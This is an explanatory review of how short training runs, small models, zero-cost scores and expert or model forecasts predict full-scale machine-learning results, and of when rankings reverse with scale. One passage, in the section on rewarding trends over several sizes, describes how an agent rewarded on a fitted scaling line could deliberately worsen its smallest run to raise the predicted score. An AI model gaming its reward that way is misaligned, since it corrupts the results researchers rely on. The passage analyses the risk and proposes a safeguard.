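Architecture search automates the choice of a network's structure. To save compute when comparing search programs, researchers use tabular benchmarks, which are published tables of results from training every network in a small, fixed set. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers 15,625 image classifiers that all repeat a small block with six connections. Each connection has one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ combinations. The table records accuracy on three image datasets after every epoch (one pass through the training data), up to 200. A search program that looks up these results instead of training networks can finish in seconds.

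*Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes an older and larger table, NAS-Bench-101. It covers 423,624 networks, each trained three times at each of four lengths (4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs), for a total of over 5 million training runs. Because such tables contain both early and final results, anyone can check how well the early results predict the final ones.

### Kinds of cheap run

Besides shortening the training or using less data or a smaller model, a team can freeze part of the network. In *Frozen Layers*, Carstensen, Mallik and colleagues (2025) leave the first layers at their random starting values and train only the later ones. They argue that, for any measure of fidelity, higher fidelity should require more resources and give more information about the full result.

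Carstensen and colleagues found that training only the final half of a model's layers, with the rest frozen, was enough to rank hyperparameter settings reliably. They tested this on small models, including a language model with 14 million weights. On a much larger model, with 1.4 billion weights, freezing most layers cut the memory needed for a training step to a third or less and made the step at least four times as fast. But a frozen run can't simply continue as a full run, because unfreezing layers partway changes the training problem.

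Stopping early avoids that problem if the short run is the beginning of the full one. A 12-epoch run can also have its own complete schedule, with the learning rate falling to its final value by epoch 12. This may better indicate how the finished network will perform, but training for 200 epochs would then require starting again.

Weight sharing takes even less compute. A team trains one large network that contains all the candidates and scores each candidate with the weights it inherits. *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020) compared these scores with the results in NAS-Bench-101. For four of the five methods it tested, the rank correlation was between −0.25 and 0.3, so the scores were almost no help in identifying the best network.

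### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving uses short runs to decide which candidates to train longer. It trains all candidates briefly, drops the worse half, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats until one is left. Each round gets the same share of the training budget, so each survivor gets about twice as much additional training as in the round before. Zohar Karnin and colleagues proposed the method in 2013 for choosing among options with random payoffs, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied it to hyperparameters.

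In the invented example below, a program starts with eight candidates and checks them after 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs. The numbers are error rates in percent. Italics mark results the program never measures because it has already dropped the candidate.

| Candidate | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 40 epochs | 80 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 | 22 | *20* |
| B | 31 | 26 | 21 | 19 |
| C | 32 | 28 | *25* | *23* |
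| D | 33 | 29 | *26* | *24* |
| E | 34 | *27* | *20* | *16* |
| F | 37 | *32* | *29* | *27* |
| G | 39 | *34* | *31* | *29* |
| H | 42 | *37* | *33* | *31* |

The program uses 200 epochs in total, compared with 640 for training all eight candidates fully. It chooses B, which ends with an error of 19%, but E, the best candidate, would have reached 16%. E learns slowly at first, as a network with a low learning rate often does, and the program drops it in the first round, before its curve crosses the others. This happens even though the ranking at 10 epochs has a rank correlation of 0.74 with the final one.

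Starting at 20 epochs would have saved E, which was third by then. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, therefore run successive halving several times with different starting points, drawing new candidates each time. For the same range of epochs, the usual formula gives this schedule:

| Starting point | Candidates at 10 | At 20 | At 40 | At 80 | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
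| 10 epochs | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| 20 epochs | – | 6 | 3 | 1 | 220 |
| 40 epochs | – | – | 4 | 2 | 240 |
| 80 epochs | – | – | – | 4 | 320 |

The last row is ordinary random search with full runs, which works even if short runs are useless. The whole schedule tests 22 candidates with about as much compute as 12 full runs. If short runs are reliable, though, most of that compute goes to rows that use it less efficiently than the first. Li and colleagues report that Hyperband can be more than ten times as fast as competing methods on a range of problems.

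Candidates like E are common in real searches. In *RANK-NOSH*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that about 70% of the NAS-Bench-201 networks in the bottom half after 10 epochs were still in the bottom half after 200. The other 30% moved into the top half, though most presumably did not become the best. The researchers therefore saved the networks they dropped and resumed training them if they compared well with later candidates.

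They also trained a model on the unfinished results to predict which of two networks is better. If one network had trained longer, the label counted it as better. In the example, the schedule's mistake would become a wrong label, teaching the model that B is better than E. The method still found networks with 73.49% validation accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. This was the best result in the table and took 5,550 epochs of training, while an earlier method used 20,000 epochs and reached 73.29%. When limited to 2,969 epochs, the method reached 73.44%, compared with 72.46% for simply stopping every network early.

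### Measured rank correlations

On all three NAS-Bench-201 datasets, the rank correlation between early and 200-epoch results reached 0.6 after a few epochs and then rose steadily. This fits the 70% figure, because if early and final scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, a candidate in the bottom half early on finishes there with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 70% when ρ is 0.6.

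Hyperparameter settings can be easier to rank. Huang and Li (2023), in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, evaluated over 11 million configurations of six kinds of model, including decision trees and image classifiers. For most kinds of model, the median rank correlation between training on 10% of the data and training on all of it was above 0.85. The top tenths of the two rankings typically shared at least three quarters of their settings (a median Jaccard index above 0.6). But on some datasets the two rankings differed widely, and a team can't tell in advance whether a new dataset is one of them.

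Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues (2023), in *PriorBand*, sorted 12 tuning tasks by the rank correlation between results after 10% of the full run and final results. They counted a correlation of at least 0.8 as high. As a check, they compared Hyperband with random search on a budget of five full runs. Hyperband's lead tended to be smaller on the low-correlation tasks, as one would expect if its early decisions there were often wrong. The tasks included translation and language modelling with transformers. However, the results came from statistical models fitted to recorded runs, and these models smooth out some of the run-to-run noise.

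PriorBand combines short runs with an expert prior. Among candidates that start at the shortest run length, it initially draws half at random and half from around the expert's suggested setting. If each run length is three times the one before, the ratio of expert to random candidates rises to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1 for candidates that start at longer lengths, so most of the exploration happens in short runs. Later, PriorBand also samples near the best setting it has found. With a good suggestion and a budget of 12 full runs, it did at least as well as Hyperband on every task. When the researchers deliberately suggested the worst of 50,000 settings, it recovered and roughly matched Hyperband.

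### Why a good correlation can fail near the top

A correlation over all candidates can be high just because short runs separate the terrible ones from the good ones. A team choosing a winner needs to tell the good ones apart, which is harder.

Let X be a candidate's score in the cheap run and Y its score in the full run, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then Y = ρX + e, where e is independent of X and has variance 1 − ρ². Keeping only the candidates with high X reduces the variance of X from 1 to some smaller value v, but it does not change the variance of e. Among the candidates that remain, the correlation is

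> ρ√v / √(ρ²v + 1 − ρ²)

The top tenth of a standard normal distribution lies above c = 1.28 and has a mean of m = 1.755. Its variance is v = 1 + cm − m², or 0.169. With ρ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.411 / √(0.108 + 0.36), or about 0.48.

| Correlation over all candidates | In the cheap run's top half | In its top tenth | In its top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
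| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

When the overall correlation between short-run and full-run results is 0.8, the short run puts about 80% of random pairs in the right order, but only about two thirds of pairs from its own top tenth. Training labels based on the short run would therefore reverse the order of about 20% of random pairs and about a third of top-tenth pairs.

A short run is still good for making a shortlist. Of 100 candidates, the best is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the one that the short run ranks first averages only 2.0. If the team fully trains the short run's top ten and picks the best of those, its pick averages about 2.45, close to the 2.5 it would get by fully training all 100.

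Satria, Sunaryono and colleagues (2026), in *QuaNAS*, fully trained the five networks with the best short runs on each of 12 new datasets of images, time series, text and tables. The rank correlation between short-run and full-run validation accuracy ranged from −0.67, on handwritten characters, to 0.87, on a chess dataset. None of the correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. With five candidates and no ties, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant at the 5% level.

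The average correlation across the 11 datasets where it is defined is more informative, at 0.28. If the rankings were unrelated, this average would have a standard error of about 0.15. So the short runs probably carried a little information about the top five, about as much as we would expect from the table for overall correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The average correlation with full-run test accuracy was only 0.05. Satria and colleagues shortlist three networks with short runs, then train those fully and choose among them by validation accuracy.

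Run-to-run noise also limits how well short runs can rank candidates. When Satria and colleagues repeated the short training of 30 random networks with a second seed, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, depending on the dataset. If the two repeats differ only by independent noise, neither ranking's correlation with the ranking from full runs can exceed the square root of the repeats' correlation with each other. For a correlation of 0.57, that limit is about 0.75, even if the full runs have no noise.

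A ranking mistake near the top may matter little. Huang and Li found that many hyperparameter settings near the best perform almost equally well.

### Scores computed without training

The evidence that takes the least compute comes from untrained networks. A program passes one small batch of data through a network with random weights and computes a score from the result. One score, grad_norm, measures the size of the gradients, which determine how training would first change the weights. Another, jacob_cov, measures how differently the network responds to different inputs. Other scores, such as the total size of the initial weights, need no data.

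Wang, Chen and colleagues tested three scores on NAS-Bench-201. The last column applies the formula above to the top 1% of networks.

| Score | Rank correlation, all networks | Top 1% by true accuracy | Top 1%, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| grad_norm | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| jacob_cov | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Size of initial weights | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

All three correlations fell, though not always by the predicted amount, and jacob_cov went from almost the best score to the worst. A high correlation over the whole table therefore doesn't show which score to trust near the top.

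Scores also rank some sets of networks much better than others. *Dynamic Ensemble of Low-fidelity Experts* (Zhao, Ning and colleagues, 2023) tested five scores on five sets using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.69 for a score called synflow and from −0.47 to 0.31 for one called plain, so a team relying on plain could do worse than by choosing at random.

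The same researchers found a better use for such scores. They trained models to predict several of the scores from a network's description, then combined these models and tuned the combination on a few real results. On one set of networks, with 25 real results, this raised Kendall's correlation on other networks from 0.25 to 0.71. Even scores that ranked networks poorly could help, because the models learned something about how networks differ by predicting them. Using a score that correlated with accuracy could also make predictions worse.

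Papers from 2026 treat these scores as evidence that a team has to check against real training. *FENAS* (2026) explains that each score usually reflects a single local property of a network, so its reliability depends on the dataset and the set of candidates. *ZAPS* (2026) starts with 13 scores and calibrates them with a limited number of real training results. *Bi-EZP* (2026) uses language models to invent combinations of scores. In the QuaNAS experiments, which of the seven scores performed best varied by dataset, and the best score's Kendall correlation with short-run accuracy ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. The number of weights was the best score on all three text datasets.

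Results from earlier searches were a better guide. Satria and colleagues estimated how much each design choice, such as depth or block type, had helped on previous datasets, then ranked networks for a new dataset by the sum of these effects. On two image datasets, the network ranked first before any training had the best short run of all 600. Without the earlier results, the same search program fell short of the best candidate by more than twice as much, averaged over the search. This is a small example of research judgment learned from outcomes. But the estimates transferred only weakly to new tabular datasets, where earlier searches had also predicted one another's results poorly.

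### Narrow choices and small full runs

The tables cover only choices that their designers listed in advance. Every network in NAS-Bench-201 uses the same block layout, for example, and the table has no results for new training objectives. Even among the networks it covers, the ranking depends on the task. Huang and Li found that the 15,625 networks ranked similarly on the three standard image datasets, but quite differently on tasks from biomechanics and computational physics.

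The candidates also tend to vary more in quality than the ideas a research team would seriously consider. A random sample of networks includes some that hardly learn, and these are easy to rank. Experienced researchers reject most ideas of that kind before running anything, so range restriction already affects the ideas they test. A correlation of 0.8 from a table could be much lower for those ideas, unless they differ in ways the table doesn't cover.

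The full runs are also small. In the QuaNAS experiments, a short run took 6 seconds on average and a full run about two and a half minutes. Huang and Li included no transformers because evaluating enough of them would have taken too much compute. Most of these comparisons also use the same network at the same size for the reduced and full runs, so they measure the error from shorter training or less data, but not whether the ranking of ideas changes as models grow.

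## Ideas that win at small scale and lose at large scale

Researchers have to compare ideas at several model sizes to find out whether their ranking changes with scale. Many rankings stay the same after a moderate increase in size, but some reverse, and repeating the small runs doesn't show which ones will.

### Crossing loss curves

A language model's loss tends to fall as a power of the compute spent on training it, a pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Suppose two ideas have these loss curves, where C is compute in units of one proxy run:

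> idea A: loss = 2.0 × C^(−0.05)
>
> idea B: loss = 2.2 × C^(−0.07)

B starts with a higher loss but improves faster. The curves cross where C^0.02 = 1.1, which gives C = 1.1^50, or about 117.

| Compute, C | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.200 | A |
| 10 | 1.783 | 1.873 | A |
| 100 | 1.589 | 1.594 | A |
| 1,000 | 1.416 | 1.357 | B |
| 10,000 | 1.262 | 1.155 | B |

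At C = 10,000, A would need 5.9 times as much compute to match B, but at C = 1, A leads by 0.2. If the noise in one run is 0.008, as in the earlier examples, that lead is about 18 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. A will therefore almost always win a comparison of single runs at C = 1, even though B is better at C = 10,000. A judge rewarded on results at C = 1 learns to prefer ideas like A, and more results at that scale make it more confident in this preference.

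### When one larger run beats many small ones

Let Δ be the true gap between two ideas at the target scale. Small runs measure a gap that averages Δ + b, where b is the bias caused by the difference in scale. If one pair of runs has noise with standard deviation s, the average of n pairs is Δ + b + e, where e averages zero and has variance s²/n. The mean squared error is then

> average of (b + e)² = b² + 2b × (average of e) + average of e² = b² + s²/n

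Repeating the small runs reduces only the noise term, s²/n, and leaves the squared bias, b², unchanged. A larger pair, with bias b′ and noise s′, is more accurate than the average of n small pairs when b′² + s′² is less than b² + s²/n. If b′² + s′² is less than b² alone, the larger pair is more accurate than the average of any number of small pairs.

The table applies this to a target of C = 1,000 with 100 units of compute for each idea. The middle column compares A with B, and the last column compares A with an idea that has the same exponent and a slightly lower loss, 1.99 × C^(−0.05).

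| Runs of each idea | Typical error, different exponents | Typical error, same exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at C = 1 | 0.259 | 0.003 |
| 10 at C = 10 | 0.149 | 0.004 |
| 1 at C = 100 | 0.065 | 0.011 |

The single larger run is four times as accurate when the exponents differ, though it would still usually show A ahead because the curves have not quite crossed. When the exponents are equal, the hundred small runs are almost four times as accurate. The better way to use the budget therefore depends on how often ideas differ in their exponents.

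### How much past progress depended on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in the history of language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this improvement to particular innovations, measuring each by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss.

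Ablations of a small transformer covered components such as the activation function, normalization and optimizer. Most changes gave gains of less than 2x. Combined with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the changes gave a 7.9x gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x. Adding other papers' estimates for innovations the ablations didn't cover still left the total below 100x at small scale.

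They then trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to how the remaining loss fell with compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A transformer with older versions of four components had an exponent of 0.089, so the newer versions gave nearly the same gain at every size.

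The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the two rules are about equally efficient at 10^19 arithmetic operations, but Chinchilla scaling is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22, the compute they give for a notable model in 2023. Later researchers attributed the 2020 recommendation partly to the small scale of the experiments behind it.

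Extrapolated to 2023, all the innovations together give a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and on that scale these two changes account for 88% of the total.

This is good evidence that small experiments can greatly understate an idea's value, but weaker evidence that they rank ideas in the wrong order. The fitted curves put the transformer ahead of the LSTM throughout the measured range, so a judge trained on results from that range would also have preferred the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas may hurt at small scale and help at large scale, but the transformer isn't an example. Their 2023 figures also extend the curves to about a million times the compute at which the fits begin.

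In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organization Forethought argues that the share could be even higher. It points out that Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, a constant gain of 2. One other paper estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, and another estimates 20 at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. Forethought also argues that larger experiments reduce the research taste needed to spot such ideas, since even a badly built transformer would now easily beat an LSTM.

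Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that progress has favored large scale but suggest another explanation, which economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have found ideas that work at large scale because their computing budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, they would have had little reason to look for such ideas and no way to confirm them, and might have found better methods for small runs instead.

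Cunningham and colleagues offer no data to distinguish this reply from the view that scale-dependent ideas are simply more valuable. They report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, which they attribute to better algorithms. This suggests that researchers can make large gains on a fixed and modest target. If the reply is right, the 88% reflects what people found while compute was growing, and may not apply to the ideas a model would find if its rewards came from small runs.

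### Rankings that reversed

Some recent experiments did find reversals, most clearly when good data was scarce. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) asked how many times a model should train on the same 100 million tokens of specialized text. This text made up 80% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary web text.

On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes over the training data gave a lower loss than 8 for models with 50 million weights. At 80 million weights, the loss was 0.104 lower with 8 passes, and 8 was better for all three seeds. At 520 million, the loss with 8 passes was lower by 0.524 in one experiment and 0.509 in another, and 8 was better in all twelve pairs of seeds. The 8-pass runs also used half as many training tokens. On text from Wikipedia, 36 passes gave a lower loss than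 24 at 35 million weights, but a loss 0.139 higher at 80 million.

Wang and Kanamori explain why more precise small experiments would not have helped. Suppose 16 passes lead by m at the small size, and the loss changes by δ₁₆ with 16 passes and δ₈ with 8 passes as the model grows. At the larger size, 8 passes lead by

> δ₁₆ − δ₈ − m

More runs at small scale improve the estimate of m but give no information about either δ. In these experiments, repetition harmed larger models more, so the changes in loss were larger than the original lead.

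The benefit of data filtering can similarly reverse with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. As compute grew, the unfiltered text went from the worst of the six datasets to the best. Models with 15 million weights showed no sign of ever doing better on it than on most of the filtered versions, but with enough training, models with at least 330 million weights did better on it than on any of the five.

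These models saw the same text many times, and filtering left them even less of it. A team with plenty of fresh, high-quality text has less need to repeat it. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on an entire pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on the data kept by one standard filter only at about 10^30 operations, far beyond current training runs. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same trend for pairs of images and text. At the smallest budget, keeping the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but looser filters did better as compute increased twentyfold.

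Small experiments can also make a filter look less effective than it would be at large scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filters meant to keep a model from learning about an unwanted subject. Filtering reduced the exponent at which loss on that subject fell with compute, so the filters had a larger effect at larger scale.

### Rankings that held

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models correctly predict which of two text collections is better for training a larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on 25 collections with three seeds each. The better collection in each pair was the one that gave the higher average score on ten benchmarks at 1 billion weights.

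Results from models with 150 million weights predicted the correct winner in about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the compute for each run. That is good for such a simple method, especially since noise affects some of the pairs. At 1 billion weights, the standard deviation between seeds for the same collection could reach 2 percentage points. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the 80% that relatively few rankings truly reversed. The measured curves often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise.

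An accuracy of 80% on all pairs can mean only about two thirds among the best candidates, as the earlier calculation for short runs showed. The largest models were also less than seven times the size of the 150-million-weight ones. A frontier model may be thousands of times larger, which gives a much wider range of sizes over which curves could cross.

König and colleagues review successful predictions across larger gaps in scale. In one case, developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how one recipe will improve is easier than choosing between recipes, since each may have its own scaling curve. They also cite several papers in which a scaling law held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

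Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, compared different recipes directly, using Meta's recommendation models. For one model, they tested 14 changes they had not used to develop the method. Six had effects larger than the noise, and the small runs ranked all six correctly, which would happen by chance once in 720 attempts. On a larger model, the small runs' average error was up to 2.15 times the noise level, but fell below it when the researchers extrapolated the training curves. The small runs used 79% to 88% less compute than full ones, so these results cover only about a five- to eightfold increase in compute.

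### Abilities that small models lack

A small experiment can't compare ideas for improving an ability that the small model does not have. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps, and an idea raises a small model's accuracy on each step from 70% to 72%. Its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.08% to 0.14%, a difference that a test of 1,000 questions could not detect. A larger model that improves from 90% to 92% on each step goes from 12% to 19% on the whole problem. Accuracy on each step rises gradually with model size, but the ability seems to appear only in the larger model because the test scores whole problems.

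Scoring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer can reveal some of this hidden progress. In the DataDecide experiments, choosing training data by small models' scores was near chance on two programming benchmarks, and this method raised its accuracy to about 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, the method didn't help predict which data would give the larger model more correct answers. Small models' scores could be used to predict which data would give the larger model a higher probability of the correct answer, but that may not be what a team wants to know.

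Reinforcement learning has a similar threshold, because a model must sometimes succeed for training to have anything to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. At a 10% success rate, 81% of groups contain one. A new reinforcement learning method could therefore seem useless on a small model and work well on a larger one. Forethought considers it likely that these methods depend strongly on scale, but found no conclusive measurements.

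### Rewarding the trend over several sizes

One remedy is to test each idea at several sizes and reward the trend. If the loss follows a power law, its logarithm falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Suppose a team tests an idea once each at C = 1, 10 and 100, and fits a line to the logarithms of the losses, y₁, y₁₀ and y₁₀₀. The prediction for C = 10,000 is

> −(7/6)y₁ + (1/3)y₁₀ + (11/6)y₁₀₀

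If the three results have equal and independent noise, the prediction for C = 10,000 has √(49/36 + 4/36 + 121/36) ≈ 2.2 times as much noise as a single result. For C = 1,000,000, the factor is 3.6. If the team tests only at C = 1, 2 and 4, the factor for C = 10,000 is 8.7, because small errors change the slope of the line much more when the test points are close together.

Extrapolating from three sizes can be worthwhile, since the two smaller runs add only 11% to the compute used by the largest. If noise is 0.4% of the loss, the predicted difference between A and B at C = 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1.2%, while the true difference is about 9%. The team would almost always choose B, even though A usually wins at all three sizes. But if two ideas have equal losses at C = 1 and exponents that differ by 0.001, the true difference at C = 10,000 is 0.9%, and the team would pick the better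 one only 77% of the time.

Real curves also bend, and a team may not know how much of the loss no model can remove. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at a single size. Amplified noise and poorly fitting curves could both explain this. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimated total gain depended on the gap between the exponents of LSTMs and transformers. Changing the gap by 25% in either direction, while keeping the losses at 10^16 operations fixed, moved the estimate from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860.

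The winner's curse applies to slopes too. If 16 ideas are equally good and the noise is 0.4%, the one with the best prediction for C = 10,000 will look about 1.6% better than average. With the three sizes above, noise gives the fitted exponent a standard deviation of about 0.0012. If the true exponents have a standard deviation of 0.001, only about 40% of an idea's apparent advantage in slope is real on average. Shrinking the fitted exponents toward their mean by that factor can correct for this.

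Basing the reward on the fitted line could also teach an agent to damage the smallest run, because y₁ has a negative weight in the prediction. A change that raises the loss by 5% at the smallest size and has no effect at the others lowers the predicted loss at C = 10,000 by about 5.5%. Rewarding the slope alone would be worse, since an idea could then earn a high reward despite a high loss at every size. A team could reduce the problem by using the fit only to choose ideas for a larger run and basing the reward on that run's result.

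### Settings that transfer to larger models

Curves can cross simply because a team tunes the small models better than the large ones. Suppose poor tuning adds 1% to an idea's loss with each tenfold increase in compute. This lowers the idea's apparent exponent by 0.0043, about the whole difference in exponent between the older and modern transformers. The theory μP addresses this problem: it gives rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings to a model's width (the number of values it processes in parallel in each layer), so that settings tuned on a narrow model also suit a wide one. In the optimizer experiments, the speedup shrank as models grew unless settings were adjusted in this way.

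Transferring settings takes far less compute than tuning every large model, and it makes a fitted slope more trustworthy, but it can't remove a real crossing, such as the one caused by repeating scarce data. μP concerns width, so a team that also changes network depth or training length may need further adjustments. Where no transfer rule exists, a team can tune each idea at several small sizes and extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the learning rate, testing eight values at each of 11 widths for each architecture. They still warn that better settings could change their results, especially for LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale.

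### Occasional large checks

König and colleagues stress that small runs alone cannot show whether their results hold at scale, so some larger runs are unavoidable. Wang and Kanamori used models with 35, 50 and 80 million weights to estimate how each repetition count's disadvantage changed with model size. They kept the three counts with the lowest predicted disadvantage at 520 million weights, then used larger runs to choose among them.

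The three selected pass counts included the best of the seven on both collections tested, medical papers and legal cases. The best count beat the one that had won at 80 million weights by 0.85 on one collection and 2.49 on the other. Keeping the top three from the 80-million-weight models missed the best count both times. Training only the selected counts at full size would have taken 65.6% less compute than training all seven, including the small runs. Relying on a single prediction was riskier. On the mathematical and scientific text, a simple fit to the smaller models predicted that 4 passes would be best for the 520-million-weight model, but 8 was better.

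Checks at large scale can also show which small experiments are fit to use as rewards. Wesanekar and colleagues advise rejecting a way of shrinking the model if it reverses the sign of more than 15% to 20% of known effects. Estimating that rate precisely takes many checks. If 3 of 20 effects reverse, the estimated rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from 3% to 38%. If 30 of 200 reverse, the interval runs from about 10% to 21%.

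Few teams can afford 200 large runs for this purpose, but a team can use a smaller number to correct errors that many ideas share. If ten checks show that small runs overrate one kind of change by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between ideas, that average is accurate to about 0.003, apart from run-to-run noise. The team can then subtract 0.05 from every small-run result for that kind of change before training a judge on it.

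## Predicting results before the experiment: experts and trained models

Asking an expert or a language model to predict a result uses less compute than even a short run on a small model. Forecasting tests compare these predictions with recorded results to measure how well experts predict and whether a model that learns from past results can do better.

### How well experts predict results

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics such as reasoning and AI agents. About two thirds had published on their topic. For each of 45 idea pairs, five researchers read both descriptions and picked the idea they expected to win on more benchmarks. Each researcher spent about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about the accuracy expected from random guessing.

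With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval runs from 35% to 63%. If the experts made independent errors and each was right 57% of the time, a majority of five would be right 63% of the time, so the test can't rule out a little individual skill. But the experts agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time, because each answer also counts toward the majority.

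Wen and colleagues also report a score of 60% for the best expert on each topic. They chose the best expert using the same pairs that produced the score, which is another case of the winner's curse. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing by coin toss would score about 69% on average, so the 60% is not evidence of skill either.

Experts did just as badly in a neighboring field, A/B testing. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience predicted the outcomes of 50 real tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when they felt highly confident. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right.

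Other tests show more skill. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts to predict results in the natural sciences. They answered only about 20% correctly, roughly the same as leading models, but their accuracy ranged from 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to 80% on those they considered most predictable. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions about advances in AI correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model given the same evidence. Expert predictions can therefore be very informative on some questions and uninformative on others, and the experts' confidence only sometimes indicates which questions those are.

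Disagreement between experts is weaker evidence against their skill than it may seem. When Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score AI safety proposals, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time before discussing them. If each picks the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

> a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 53% would then mean that each researcher was right 62% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 49% over all judgments, so discussion alone did not help. It was 68% when the researcher felt strongly confident, which would correspond to an accuracy of 80%. The researchers may share some errors, which would make these accuracy estimates too high.

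### Models trained on published results

Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract their idea pairs from conference papers, then dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. This left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair includes at least one idea published after June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff.

Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common mistake was treating a higher score as better on a measure where lower is better, which reverses the label. The students then cross-checked one another's work in four rounds, and the rate of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The training pairs were not checked this way, so a tenth or more of their labels may be wrong.

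Fine-tuning on these pairs raised the model's accuracy on the full test set from 51.9% to 77%. On the 45 pairs that the experts judged, the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), seven more than the experts' majority vote. As calculated earlier, 45 pairs are probably too few to establish a lead of this size. The larger test is good evidence that past results improved the model's own prior.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 ideas, each paired with its baseline. The ideas came from the project in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one, and they were unpublished, so no model could have had access to the results. The system picked the winner 63.6% of the time (95% interval: 47% to 78%). If the baseline won in 60% of these pairs, always choosing it would have done nearly as well.

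Mule and colleagues built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas from the leaderboards of PapersWithCode, a website that collected benchmark results. They converted each leaderboard's results to a common scale and measured the gap between paired ideas in standard deviations of that leaderboard's scores. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen3 and tested it on 869 pairs.

| Gap between the ideas | Test pairs | Trained Qwen3 | GPT-5 |
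|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 standard deviation | 494 | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| About 2 standard deviations | 284 | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| About 3 standard deviations | 91 | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| All | 869 | 77.1% | 61.1% |

The trained model did worse on closer pairs, but even the closest pairs in the table differ by at least 0.8 standard deviations. If leaderboard scores were normally distributed, about 43% of random pairs would be closer than that, and the ideas a team seriously considers would probably be closer still. The 77.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do on the hardest choices.

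Training on written reasoning helped less than training on the bare labels. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, keeping only those that led to the right answer, and it scored 48%. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen3 that explain their choices, and these scored at most 72.7%. Some of the explanations became superficial, such as that one idea was more recent, even though neither description had a date.

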